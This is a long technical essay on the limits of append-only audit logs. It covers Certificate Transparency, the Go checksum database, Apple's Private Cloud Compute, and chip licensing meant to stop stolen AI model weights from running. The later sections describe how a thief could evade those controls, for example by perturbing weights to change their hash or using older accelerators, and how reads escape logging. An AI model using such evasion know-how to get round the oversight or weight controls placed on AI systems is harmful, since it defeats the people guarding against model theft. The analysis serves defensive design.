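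After the takeover, the machine will record "whatever the attacker wants it to write", and Schneier and Kelsey conclude that no security measure can protect those entries. They present their technique as a substitute for a fast, reliable and permanent connection over which the machine could send every entry somewhere safe as it is created. Such a connection would secure the seven records, but it would not reveal the eighth copy if the attacker already controlled the machine, because the machine would send nothing about it.

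If the machine recorded signs of the break-in before the intruder took control, those protected entries survive, and investigators can use them to work out from what time to distrust the log. But the entries don't show what the intruder copied afterwards.

Kelsey later stated the condition more broadly in a mailing list message reproduced in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), writing that cryptographic audit logs work only "if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". A submitter that its owner set up from the start to leave out certain reads does not meet this condition either.

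### How recent designs state the limit

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that logs the actions of AI agents and publishes hashes of the log on a blockchain. Its goals include integrity but explicitly exclude completeness, because the recorder cannot guarantee that every event reaches it. In the paper's tests, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork tried at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. All of these attacks involved events the recorder had already received.

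The system groups its events into batches, typically of 100, and publishes a hash for each batch that incorporates the previous batch's hash. An auditor can therefore detect a missing batch, but cannot tell from the log alone whether someone suppressed a single event within a batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recording gateway in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that can prove which software it is running. Outsiders could then check that the gateway runs the published code, which would make the gateway harder to bypass. They do not expect this to guarantee a complete log, since an attacker might steal the key used for the proof or act outside the isolated part.

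*AuditWeave* (2026), a design for logging AI-assisted work, assumes that the system records events honestly. The log can show what the system recorded, but not whether that record matches what happened.

In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) formally define the limit. Their system controls which actions a robot may carry out and keeps a hash-chained record of each decision. They define the log's security as a game in which an adversary receives a valid log whose final hash someone has signed or stored elsewhere. The adversary may then change, insert, delete or reorder records, or cut off the end, and wins if the altered log still verifies against that hash. They prove that an efficient adversary has only a negligible chance of winning.

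The log already exists when this game begins, so failing to record an event is not one of the adversary's moves. Chepuri and Srivastava write that the game assumes the logging component records events correctly, and does not guarantee that every event was logged. They state this explicitly because they think descriptions of security systems often make audit integrity sound broader than it is.

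## How Certificate Transparency makes browsers demand logging

Certificate Transparency logs cannot reveal a certificate that nobody submitted to them, but browsers discourage the omission by rejecting certificates that arrive without signed certificate timestamps (SCTs). A certificate authority can still skip the logs, but most visitors' browsers will then reject its customer's certificate.

### What a certificate authority does

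A browser that connects to a bank's website must check that the server belongs to the bank. The server sends a certificate, which links the bank's domain name to a public key and is signed by a certificate authority. Before signing, the authority should check that the applicant controls the domain. The browser verifies the signature, checks that the authority is in its root store (the list of authorities that the browser's maker trusts), and makes the server prove that it holds the matching private key.

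In general, any authority in the root store can issue a certificate for any domain, so even if the bank chooses its own authority carefully, another authority's mistake can expose it. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says that one rogue authority is enough to put everyone at risk. In 2011 intruders broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Someone who has such a certificate for the bank's domain, along with its private key, and can intercept a victim's traffic can pose as the bank and read the victim's password without the browser showing a warning.

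The bank takes no part in this and may never learn that the certificate exists. The DigiNotar break-in helped motivate Certificate Transparency, which gives the bank a public place to find a wrong certificate but does not stop an authority from issuing one.

### From precertificate to browser check

Suppose a bakery wants a 90-day certificate for its website. The certificate has to contain the logs' promises to publish it, but the logs have to see its contents before they can promise anything. Authorities solve this with a precertificate, a preliminary version that browsers do not accept. Andrew Ayer, whose company SSLMate monitors the logs, describes the steps in agwa.name's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025):

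1. The authority creates a precertificate with the details of the certificate it intends to issue.
2. It submits the precertificate to several logs.
3. Each log returns an SCT.
4. The authority embeds the SCTs in the final certificate and gives it to the bakery.
5. When somebody visits the site, the browser checks that the certificate has SCTs from enough logs that it recognises. If not, it shows an error page and does not load the site.

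In the last step, the browser needs only a list of recognised logs and their public keys, and does not contact any log. Google updates Chrome's list every day. Apple publishes its own list, and Firefox and Edge use Chrome's.

The log's record describes the precertificate, so strictly speaking it records an intention. An authority could log a precertificate and never issue the certificate.

Each log accepts only certificates that expire within a set period, typically six months, so that its operator can eventually shut it down. The logs in use follow either the original specification, RFC 6962, or the newer static-ct-api. Ayer calls RFC 9162, which was meant to replace RFC 6962, dead on arrival, partly because it broke compatibility with existing systems. The hash tree works the same way in all of them.

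### How many promises Chrome requires

Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* sets the number of SCTs by the certificate's lifetime:

| Certificate lifetime | Embedded SCTs from different logs | Different log operators |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 180 days | 2 | at least 2 |
| More than 180 days | 3 | at least 2 |

At least one of the SCTs must come from a log that Chrome fully recognises when it checks the certificate. The others may come from logs that Google has since retired, provided the logs signed them before retirement. Otherwise, retiring one log could break every certificate that relied on it. A server can also send SCTs separately from the certificate while setting up the connection. Chrome then requires two SCTs from currently recognised logs with different operators, whatever the certificate's lifetime, but most servers do not support this method.

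Google used to require that one of the logs be its own. *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) explains that there were few other log operators in the early years, and Google dropped the requirement in April 2022, a year after it began checking samples of SCTs. Mozilla's numbers for Firefox are the same as Chrome's, according to *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (Wilson, 2025).

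If an up-to-date Chrome enforces the rule and accepts the bakery's certificate, at least two logs run by different operators have signed promises to publish its details. An authority could get a secret certificate past the check only if every log whose SCT it used broke its promise. Longer-lived certificates need a third SCT, which makes this less likely, but one operator may run two of the three logs, so two dishonest operators would still be enough.

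The guarantee covers only certificates accepted by browsers that require logging. An authority could issue others without logging them, but those browsers would reject them, so these unlogged certificates matter little to someone worried about impersonation in those browsers.

### Sixteen authorities whose certificates failed

Browsers apply the rule strictly, even to certificates that appear in public logs. In December 2025, Ayer reported that 16 authorities had issued certificates that some or all of the main browsers rejected, with messages such as "This Connection Is Not Private".

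Most of the trouble came from new logs for certificates expiring in the first half of 2027. Google had accepted two of its own logs late, because someone set a timer to 70 days instead of 30. Up-to-date browsers recognised these logs, but older installations might not. Two logs run by the authority DigiCert were missing from Apple's list, so Apple devices did not count their SCTs. Many other logs were ready, and the published lists showed which ones. The authorities had either ignored a log's status or looked only at Chrome's list.

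Ayer found the faulty certificates by searching SSLMate's 51-terabyte copy of the logs. For every precertificate submitted to those four logs, he checked whether the matching final certificate had enough SCTs from widely recognised logs. When he could not find the final certificate, he counted the other logs that held the precertificate. If fewer than three of them were ready for general use, the certificate could not have passed.

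Two authorities also made a smaller error when copying SCTs. Logs that follow the newer specification fill in a field that older logs leave empty. Cybertrust Japan discarded the field's contents, and the Korean authority NAVER copied them in the wrong encoding. Either change invalidates the log's signature, so browsers ignore the SCT.

When Ayer published his post, five of the 16 had fixed their systems. The other 11 had issued faulty certificates within the previous two days, a week after his first public warning. None of them seems to have been hiding anything. They had logged their precertificates and wanted the certificates to work, but browsers still rejected the certificates. This is good evidence that the check works, but it cannot show how many authorities issue certificates in secret, because Ayer's search started from precertificates that were already logged.

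### The time between promise and publication

After signing an SCT, a log's operator must add the certificate to the tree within a set time, called the maximum merge delay. For one log run by the company Sectigo, the list entry reproduced by Ayer sets this delay at 24 hours. Browsers accept the SCT as soon as the operator signs it, so an attacker who obtained SCTs from two such logs at the same time could use the certificate for 24 hours before either operator had to publish it.

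Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* limits the delay to one minute for logs that follow static-ct-api. Almost half the logs for the first half of 2027 are of this kind. If one of them is among the logs that sign, and it meets that limit, the secret period shrinks from a day to a minute. The owner of the affected domain still has to notice the entry, usually through a monitoring service that downloads the logs and sends alerts.

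Once the delay has passed, the visitor's browser could use the SCT it holds to ask the log for an inclusion proof, but each request would reveal to the log operator which site the user had visited. In *Opt-in SCT Auditing*, Stark and Thompson (2020) considered this an unacceptable leak of browsing history. Under their design for Chrome, volunteers' browsers would send a sample of SCTs to Google, which would check them against the logs.

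### How Chrome audits SCTs

Google began auditing SCTs with users who had chosen Enhanced Safe Browsing, its strongest protection against dangerous sites. *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing* (DeBlasio, 2021) announced a plan to include everyone who had not switched Safe Browsing off. Two years later, DeBlasio described the arrangement then in place in a discussion started by Wang (2022), *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* With enhanced protection, Chrome sends Google the sampled certificate, its SCTs and the site's name. With default protection, Chrome first looks up one SCT, revealing only a group of SCTs that includes it, and sends the details only if Google should have a record of that SCT but does not. With Safe Browsing off, Chrome does no auditing.

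Lehmkuhl (2024), in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, asked the engineers how often Chrome audits SCTs. Chris Thompson replied that Chrome samples one connection in 10,000. Under default protection, it picks one of the certificate's SCTs at random and skips the lookup if that SCT is among 1,024 popular ones already stored on the device. It also sends at most three full reports over the lifetime of an installation. Thompson expected most users to make few audits or none. Chrome also stores its decisions about SCTs it has already considered, so repeated visits to a site add few chances to sample.

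The audits have found SCTs for certificates that were missing from the logs, most recently, at the time of the exchange, when Sectigo's Sabre 2025h1 log missed its merge deadline. The chance of catching an attack depends on how many people see the certificate. If *n* different users each make one connection that Chrome could sample, the chance that it samples at least one of them is

```
1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n
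```

This comes to about 1% for 100 users, 63% for 10,000 and 95% for 30,000, assuming that nobody blocks the audit, that the affected users have Safe Browsing on and that none of the logs added the certificate as promised. A forged certificate shown to half the visitors of a large site would probably be detected, but one shown to a single dissident almost certainly would not. DeBlasio told Lehmkuhl that the auditor was ineffective against a targeted attack but worked well for detecting accidental faults in logs.

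Stark and Thompson pointed out that an attacker could improve these odds by watching a victim's traffic to learn whether the browser sends reports, or by blocking the reports while the victim remains on a network the attacker controls. They planned to have Chrome store failed reports and retry later, but expected that a determined or lucky attacker could always evade the audit.

Raising the sampling rate would help, but it would also reveal more about what people read. Lehmkuhl calculated that the group lookup hides less than its designers thought. More than 95% of page loads go to the million most popular domains, so Google could usually narrow a lookup to about two plausible candidates. DeBlasio agreed. He considered the loss of privacy small at one connection in 10,000, but said the problem ruled out a higher rate under the present scheme. The rate would have to rise by several orders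 of magnitude to change what Google gets from auditing.

Lehmkuhl suggested using private information retrieval, a family of techniques that let a client look something up without revealing the query to the server. Chrome could then audit visits to less popular sites more often. For example, sampling one in 2,500 of the least popular 5% of visits would raise costs by about 15%.

### Watching the logs themselves

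Google also tests the logs directly. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a monitoring program called Monologue, which checks that logs respond, that they include certificates on time and that their trees remain consistent. Chrome's security engineers take turns handling the incidents it finds and aim to respond within 24 hours. Serious cases go to a public mailing list and can lead Google to retire the log.

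For these tests, Google asks each operator to accept certificates from a root that Google controls. Google can then submit its own certificates and check whether they appear in the log before the deadline. It can remove a log from Chrome at any time and for any reason, so an operator who fails the tests risks running a log whose SCTs are no longer useful to certificate authorities.

These tests would quickly expose an unreliable log, but they might miss one whose operator omits only a single certificate issued for an attack. To detect the omission, Google would first have to encounter that certificate's SCT, which perhaps only the attacker and a few victims ever see. The main protection against this is the requirement for several logs with different operators.

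### Software that accepts certificates without SCTs

Mail programs, phone apps and programs that look up internet addresses rely on certificates, as browsers do. Cloudflare writes that most address-lookup programs do not require SCTs. Chrome can therefore reject an unlogged certificate that another program on the same computer accepts.

Chrome makes exceptions to its logging requirement. A company's administrator can turn the requirement off for certain certificates through device settings. Chrome also does not enforce it for certificates from a root that somebody has installed on the device, as DeBlasio explained in Wang's discussion. Companies install such roots for their internal sites, but anyone who can add a root to a victim's computer can also use unlogged certificates against that victim.

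The exception that affects ordinary users depends on the age of the log list. Under Google's policy, Chrome stops enforcing the rule if it has missed updates and its newest list is more than 70 days old. It then accepts publicly trusted certificates with no SCTs. According to Ayer, Firefox and Edge have the same cut-off.

The cut-off allows new logs to come into use. An old browser's list lacks the newer logs, so if the browser kept enforcing the rule, it would reject more and more good certificates. With the cut-off, Google can be sure that 70 days after it adds a log to the list, every browser either recognises the log or has stopped checking. However, someone who can keep a computer from updating for ten weeks can also remove this protection, though a browser that old will have other security holes.

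### The duty on authorities since June 2026

For years authorities could openly keep certificates out of the logs. DigiCert (2026) recalls that some customers asked for this because they wanted to hide a domain name in the certificate for branding, privacy or network security reasons. Google did not treat such certificates as wrongly issued. They failed in browsers, but that did not matter to customers who used them elsewhere.

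Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) changed this for the authorities in Chrome's root store. Since 15 June 2026 they must ensure that "all TLS server authentication precertificates" are in at least one recognised log before issuing the corresponding certificates. Until then Google had only recommended logging them, within 24 hours. DigiCert removed its opt-out on 1 June and now directs customers who want secrecy to private certificates, which browsers do not trust by default.

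DigiCert told customers that the policy requires authorities to log both precertificates and final certificates, but the policy still only recommends logging final certificates, using the word "SHOULD". This makes little difference in the normal process, because the precertificate already reveals the domain names and the issuer. Read literally, though, the requirement does not cover a certificate issued without a precertificate. Google probably did not intend this gap, and DigiCert tells customers that there are no exceptions.

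Suppose an authority in Chrome's root store issues a certificate for a company's mail server without logging it. Only mail programs will ever see the certificate, so Chrome's check at the time of connection has no effect. But the new policy requires authorities to log even certificates that no browser will check, so this authority has broken a rule. It must publish an incident report, and Google may restrict it or remove it from the root store.

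But somebody has to find out about the certificate first. The authority might report itself, an annual audit might turn up the omission, or a stranger might come across the certificate on the mail server. If none of this happens, the authority has broken the rule without consequence and the logs look complete. A browser can refuse the certificate without anyone reporting it, because the browser receives the certificate and can check whether the SCTs are missing. Refusal also works against thieves who have stolen an authority's keys, as at DigiNotar, and do not care about the authority's standing with Google.

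Recording a certificate in one log satisfies the duty to log, but Chrome rejects a certificate with only one SCT.

### Certificates that contain their own proof

Browser makers are preparing a new kind of certificate that eliminates the separate promise. Their immediate reason is that quantum computers could forge the signatures now in use. The replacement signatures are much larger, and an ordinary secure connection carries several, including one in every SCT. According to Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026), simply swapping them in would add enough data to break roughly 5% of connections on real networks.

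Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes the alternative, Merkle Tree Certificates. The authority puts the details of perhaps millions of certificates in one hash tree and signs the tree head. The website sends the browser a short inclusion proof instead of a chain of signatures, and the browser checks the proof against a tree head it trusts.

With SCTs, an authority can issue a certificate first and rely on a log's promise to publish the record later. Merkle Tree Certificates require the authority to add the entry to the tree before it can produce a proof that browsers will accept. This removes both the risk that a log breaks its promise and the merge delay during which a working certificate is missing from the tree. Google writes that "it is impossible to issue a certificate without including it in a public tree".

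The inclusion proof alone supports all of that sentence except the word "public", because an authority could still show its victims a split view. Google's plan therefore includes mirroring cosigners, witnesses that also keep copies of the tree. Prospective authorities could first prove their reliability in that role. If browsers require the cosigners' signatures and the cosigners are honest, the tree contains every certificate of this type that a browser will accept.

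In February 2026, Google published a timetable for introducing Merkle Tree Certificates. It was already testing them with Cloudflare on real traffic, with a conventional certificate backing up each new one. In the first quarter of 2027, Google plans to invite established log operators to help issue the first public Merkle Tree Certificates. In the third quarter, it plans to open a separate root store for them alongside the existing one.

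The industry has largely settled on this approach. Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, chose it in a roadmap of June 2026. *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (Zorz, 2026) reported that Cloudflare is setting up its own authority, which has applied to four root programs and will issue the new certificates from early 2027. On 3 December 2026, Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for full protection against quantum computers from 2029 to 2027, citing research accelerated by AI. The same day, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) gave "very early next year" as the target for availability. Companies were testing their software with one another's, and most other major browsers had announced support. Until the new certificates are in general use, the public web depends on SCTs.

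### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

A public log helps catch a wrongly issued certificate only if somebody reads the log. Cloudflare runs a free service at the IP address 1.1.1.1 that translates domain names into addresses for millions of devices. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. All of them went into public logs, but Cloudflare did not act until September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued.

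Fina told Cloudflare that it had made the certificates for internal tests and that someone had entered the wrong addresses. The certificates fit this account, since they named a fictional company, TEST D.D., and domains such as test12.hr, most of them unregistered. Fina revoked several within minutes, but others remained valid for weeks or months. Three were still valid on 3 September 2025, when Zhang (2025) described the case publicly in *Incident Report*.

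Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice the certificates because it operates logs and runs a monitoring service that warns customers about unexpected certificates for their domains. But the service failed to send alerts for certificates issued for IP addresses. Cloudflare also had too many names and certificates to review them all by hand, and had not built good enough filters. The alerts were so noisy that it had not switched them on for all its own domains. Even after outsiders noticed the certificates, Cloudflare's staff misjudged two reports sent through its vulnerability programme before they picked up a third from a public mailing list.

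An attacker would have needed the private key for one of the certificates, a way to intercept traffic, and a victim whose software trusted Fina. Fina says it kept the keys under its control and destroyed them, but Cloudflare cannot verify this. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse but acknowledges that it probably would not have seen an interception close to the user. Chrome, Firefox, Apple's systems and Android did not trust Fina, but Microsoft's root store did.

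Fina was not in Chrome's root store, so Chrome's policies gave it no reason to log the certificates. The programs most at risk were those that send address lookups to 1.1.1.1, and most of them do not require SCTs either. Cloudflare therefore calls the discovery lucky, and says it is working to get such programs to require SCTs.

Cloudflare searched the logs for every certificate issued for its names and concluded that Fina's were the only unauthorised ones. This is a strong result for browsers that enforce the logging rule, because they would normally reject an unlogged certificate, but it is much weaker for address-lookup programs. If another authority had issued a thirteenth certificate for 1.1.1.1 without logging it, most of those programs could have accepted it, and Cloudflare's search would not have found it.

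## When refusal by a relying party can force logging

An up-to-date Chrome would reject the unlogged thirteenth certificate, but most address-lookup programs could accept it. The outcome depends on the relying party, which is whoever must accept an object before it is useful.

The Trillian guide compares a log to an observatory rather than a police officer, and advises designers to ask first why they are logging and what else has to exist around the log. For certificates, browsers do the policing, and they can do it under four conditions:

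- **Somebody else must accept the object before it is useful.** A forged certificate lets an attacker pose as a bank only if the victim's browser accepts it.
- **The relying party checks for proof of logging.** Chrome does this by requiring SCTs.
- **The relying party has no interest in helping the cheat.** The person using the browser is the one who would lose a password.
- **The object is hard to use where nobody checks.** Certificates meet this condition only in part, because mail programs and address-lookup programs also rely on them.

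When all four conditions hold, anyone who skips the log ends up with an object that relying parties will refuse. Two other systems use refusal the same way, for software instead of certificates.

### The Go checksum database

Programmers who use the language Go build their programs partly from modules, which are packages of other people's code that a tool called the go command downloads. The tool used to accept whatever it downloaded the first time as the right code. Cox and Valsorda (2019) pointed out that the module's author, or an attacker who intercepted the connection or broke into the hosting site, could substitute different code under the same version number. A developer might review a module carefully, only for a colleague to download something else the next day.

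They proposed a public log of module hashes, the checksum database, and defined a correct download as the same code that everyone else gets. The go command has used the database by default since version 1.13, according to Go's page on the service. Go's reference manual for modules describes the check:

1. The go command downloads a module and computes a hash from the names and contents of its files.
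2. It looks for the module in go.sum, a file in the developer's project that lists the hashes of modules already in use. If the listed hash differs, the command reports a security error and deletes the download.
3. If go.sum has no hash for the module, the command requests the record from the checksum database. The reply contains the hash, the record's position in the log and a signed tree head.
4. The command checks an inclusion proof for the record, and a consistency proof against the tree head it saved last time.
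5. If the hash in the record matches the download, the command adds it to go.sum and keeps the module.

The first time a developer downloads a version of a Go module with the default settings, the database fetches the module from its source and records the hash before replying. Certificate authorities have to submit their own certificates, but a module's author submits nothing and so has no opportunity to leave a version out.

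If the database cannot supply a record, the download fails. Cox and Valsorda insisted on this because an attacker could otherwise block traffic to the database and make every module appear genuine.

A lot of Go code is still unlogged. An attacker can keep an altered copy of a popular module on a server, but the go command will reject it because its hash does not match the log. A version that nobody has ever downloaded is also unlogged, but it has harmed nobody. Companies can exempt their private modules, which the command accepts without checking the log. Cox and Valsorda considered this acceptable because developers who use private code already trust the servers that hold it. Developers can also turn off the log check or copy code from a website by hand, but they give up their own protection by doing so. An attacker able to change those settings on a developer's computer could probably tamper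 with the code directly.

The log prevents an author from giving harmless code to reviewers and a malicious version to one victim under the same version number. It does not establish that a module is safe, because the database records the hash of malicious code just as it records any other.

All of this depends on the go command doing the check correctly, and until May 2026 it did not. OSV's *GO-2026-4984* (2026), an entry in a public list of software flaws, describes the mistake. Many developers download modules through a proxy, an intermediate server that can also pass on the database's replies. The database signs its records, so a malicious proxy could not alter a hash. However, it could return a reply with no entry for the module, or an entry for an unrelated one, and the go command would treat the download as verified. The Go developers fixed this in versions 1.25.10 and 1.26.3. Before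 then, a malicious proxy could have supplied its users with unlogged code, including altered versions of the Go tools, without tampering with the log.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

iPhones and other Apple devices send some AI requests to Apple's servers because the models needed are too large to run on the device. These servers have to decrypt a request to answer it, so a user would like to know what software will handle the decrypted text. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system, introduced in 2024, in which the device checks the software before sending anything.

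For each release of the server software, Apple publishes measurements in an append-only log. A measurement is a hash of the code. The check then works as follows:

1. When a server starts, its security hardware measures the code it loads and allows only code that Apple has signed.
2. The server produces an attestation, a signed statement of these measurements. The signing key belongs to the server's hardware, and Apple has issued a certificate for it.
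3. The user's device receives attestations from several servers and verifies the certificates and signatures.
4. It looks for the measurements in the public log.
5. The device encrypts the request so that only servers that passed both checks can decrypt it.

Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write this rule as a formula. For server software *B* with measurement *m(B)* and a log *L*, the device accepts the server if

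```
VerifyAttestation(m(B))  and  m(B) is in L
```

Apple can write and run any software in a laboratory without logging it. This does little harm to users, because their devices will not send requests to a server running unlogged software. Anyone who wants to read the requests has to get past this check, and the device's owner has every reason to want the check enforced.

But Apple also writes the device's software, so users rely on Apple to keep the check in place. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) took apart the programs on Macs and iPhones and identified privatecloudcomputed, the one that validates attestations. This was necessary because Apple has released only part of the source code, and outsiders cannot rebuild the programs to confirm that they match it. Published code can differ from what runs. They also found that Apple's server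 code included a signature check on one type of access token, but the check appeared to be switched off. That check protects Apple against abuse of the service, not users' data. It would be much more serious if the attestation check on the device were inactive.

An attacker with physical access to a server might also tamper with its hardware to make it attest to software it is not running. Apple tries to make this harder by photographing the components at high resolution before sealing each server with a tamper switch. A device also encrypts each request for only a small subset of servers, so a compromised server could read only a few of them. In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that, for components that could leak user data, attestation there depends on security hardware from at least two independent vendors. Apple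 also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in use.

Logged software can still misbehave. Husain and Nguyen built a small imitation of the system with two programs that process photographs. One returned the finished photograph and kept nothing, while the other also kept a gradient, a set of numbers used to adjust a model during training. Both programs had logged measurements and passed the client's checks, and their outputs were identical byte for byte on 27 photographs. The researchers could reconstruct a 64 × 64 pixel image almost perfectly from the gradient computed from it, which took up about 48 kilobytes. The test shows only that a client applying the formula above would accept such a program, and the researchers do not suggest that Apple runs one.

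Apple promises to release each software image within 90 days of logging it, or sooner in some cases, so researchers can look for such behaviour. Until they find it, devices will keep accepting the software. The log records which software could receive requests, but not what that software did with any particular request.

### A stolen weight file

In the running example, somebody made an eighth copy of the weight file without leaving a record. Suppose the thief takes the copy home on a disk and wants to use the model.

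A certificate is useless unless other people believe it. Someone who steals a weight file does not need anyone else to accept the file, because it gives the same results whether or not the person running it has permission.

Nothing checks for proof of logging, either. The software that runs models has to read the file's format but doesn't need a record of where the file came from. If a developer added a check to its own software, the thief could remove the check or use another program.

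The closest thing to a relying party here is the thief who loads the stolen file. Someone whose browser accepts a forged certificate is harmed by the forgery, but the thief benefits from the file at someone else's expense and so has an interest in helping the cheat.

The thief also chooses the hardware, so they can easily use the file where nobody checks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that cloud companies ask customers who want more than a certain amount of computing to identify themselves before renting machines. The company would then know who the customer was, but not which weights the customer loaded, and a thief who already had suitable machines would not need to rent any.

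If a thief sold access to the model, customers could demand an attestation like Apple's before sending a request, though some would prefer a cheaper service and not ask for one. A criminal group or an intelligence service using the model for its own purposes would have no customers to demand one.

| Object | Relying party | Check | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website certificate | Browser | SCTs from enough recognised logs | Certificates used in programs that do not require SCTs |
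| Public Go module | The go command | Hash matches the logged record | Private modules and code obtained without the tool |
| Private Cloud Compute server | User's device | Attested software is in the log | Misuse of data by logged software; servers with subverted hardware |
| Stolen weight file | The thief | None | Every unlogged copy |

### Chips that refuse unlicensed weights

The thief still needs chips to run the stolen weights. Large models run on accelerators, specialised processors that only a few companies design, and these could in principle do the checking that the browser does. A developer would log the hash of a weight file together with the chips that may run it, and an authority would sign a licence for that entry. The chip would hash any weights before running them and refuse those without a matching licence. The stolen copy could still exist without a record, like an altered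 Go module on an attacker's server, but the thief could not run it on such a chip.

Most published designs for chip licences limit how much computing a chip does, not which model it runs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a 2025 proposal, describes licences that unlock a set number of operations, after which the chip stops or slows down until its owner gets another licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes metering clock cycles, partly because all AI chips can count them. A thief who owned a licensed chip could run stolen weights on it until the allowance ran out.

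A licence for particular weights is a less developed idea. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a 2024 research agenda, lists as an unanswered question how to ensure that weights run only if the chip has verified a licence. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a signed licence that a chip could verify offline. The licence would name a model, a computing budget and a period of validity.

#### What the hardware would have to do

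Some of the parts exist. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), NVIDIA's H100 accelerator has keys fused into it at manufacture, verifies its firmware's signature at startup, and supports attestation. *Ascend-CC* (2024) presents a research design for Huawei accelerators in which the model's provider encrypts the weights and attaches authentication codes, and the accelerator decrypts the weights only after a series of checks succeeds. The design protects a provider's model from a dishonest host. To stop a thief, the accelerator would also have to reject models that came without codes.

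The chip also has to withstand tampering by its owner. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each accelerator, with every block controlling a simple but essential operation. A block generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, which signs a licence valid only for that number. The block verifies the signature and adds to its usage allowance, which then falls with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use roughly 0.5% of an H100's transistors.

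The random numbers would also make stolen weights harder to use. If a licence named only the model, a thief could copy it along with the weights, but a licence tied to one block's random number would not work on another chip.

Petrie mentions licences for specific weights only as future work. Metering requires a chip only to count its operations, whatever they are for, but enforcing a licence for specific weights would require it to identify which numbers are the weights. A thief might present the weights as ordinary input data to a licensed program that multiplies tables of numbers, which is most of what running a model involves. The thief could also easily evade a list of forbidden hashes by changing a few of the weights very slightly, which gives the file a new hash while barely affecting the model. If the chip instead refused everything without a licence, the altered file would not run,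 but the thief could apply to license it as a new model. The authority would have to recognise the stolen model, and everyone with a legitimate model would have to apply as well.

#### Who would hold the keys

Whoever holds the signing key decides which models can run, so *Resourced Authority* calls the key the locus of governance authority. Anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences. Petrie suggests dividing control so that several independent parties must cooperate to sign, and using different keys for different batches of chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that some licences could require signatures from all or a majority of a group of governments.

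A valid signature would show that the key holders had approved the licence, but they could have signed it in secret without logging it. To force logging, the chip would also have to require an inclusion proof under a tree head that outside witnesses had signed.

#### How many chips would need the check

Browsers update within days or weeks, but the necessary circuits cannot be added to a chip after it is made. Petrie notes that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace what is already in use. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), full chip-level governance is not yet available for most hardware. A thief could use older accelerators, or ones from a manufacturer outside the scheme.

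Petrie mainly aims to prevent the unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips, for instance by a secret project with a billion dollars to spend. Preventing this would seriously hinder someone training a large model. But running a finished model for a small group takes far fewer chips, so a thief might need to unlock only a handful, or find a handful that never had a lock.

Encrypting the weights would avoid the need to replace every chip. In the "model locking" scheme that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe, chips encrypt the weights during training, and only authorised chips can decrypt and run them. A regulator or a group of safety assessors would control the keys. A thief could not run the encrypted file on an old accelerator, because old accelerators would have no key. The scheme would not stop the developer from misusing the model.

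*AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes today's protected processors as useful but not built to withstand sustained attack by the most capable adversaries. It proposes going further with a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that stores the weights and does all the computing inside. The start-up Taalas goes further still by building the weights permanently into the chip, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026).

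These designs are meant to keep a usable copy from getting out. If somebody obtains the weights unencrypted, through a hardware weakness or from a file the developer saved before locking them, any ordinary accelerator can run that copy without a licence.

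## How events go unrecorded on paths that are meant to be logged

A thief can use stolen weights without showing them to anyone who would ask for a log entry, so the developer has to record each read as it happens. The thief in the running example may have made the eighth copy by a route that had no recorder, but a read can also go unrecorded on a route that has one.

### The reference monitor

In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data against that program's permissions. Programs must not be able to tamper with it, it must run on every access, and it must be small enough to test and analyse thoroughly. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the name "complete mediation" to the principle that a system must check every access to every object. An access log can be complete only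 if every read also passes through the recorder. A mediated path is a route to the data where a component checks and records each access.

Saltzer and Schroeder also considered whether reliable records of a break-in could replace measures to prevent one. They noted that computer systems seldom took this approach, because a clever intruder could undo the records too.

Lim, Stelea and colleagues report in *Secure Namespaced Kernel Audit for Containers* that audit tools built on reference monitors produce much better logs than the operating system's built-in tools. But the reference-monitor tools take too many resources to adapt to individual containers (isolated programs that share one machine), and they often require extensive changes to the operating system.

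### From a read to a log entry

A program cannot read a file on its own. It makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The record of that call then goes through several steps:

1. **Interception.** A recorder in the kernel notices the call and checks whether its rules cover it.
2. **Buffering.** The recorder puts a record in a buffer, an area of memory where it waits for a separate program, the collector.
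3. **Transport.** The collector writes the record to disk or sends it to another server.
4. **Submission.** The submitter turns it into an entry and sends it to the append-only log.
5. **Publication.** The log operator adds the entry to the Merkle tree and signs a tree head.

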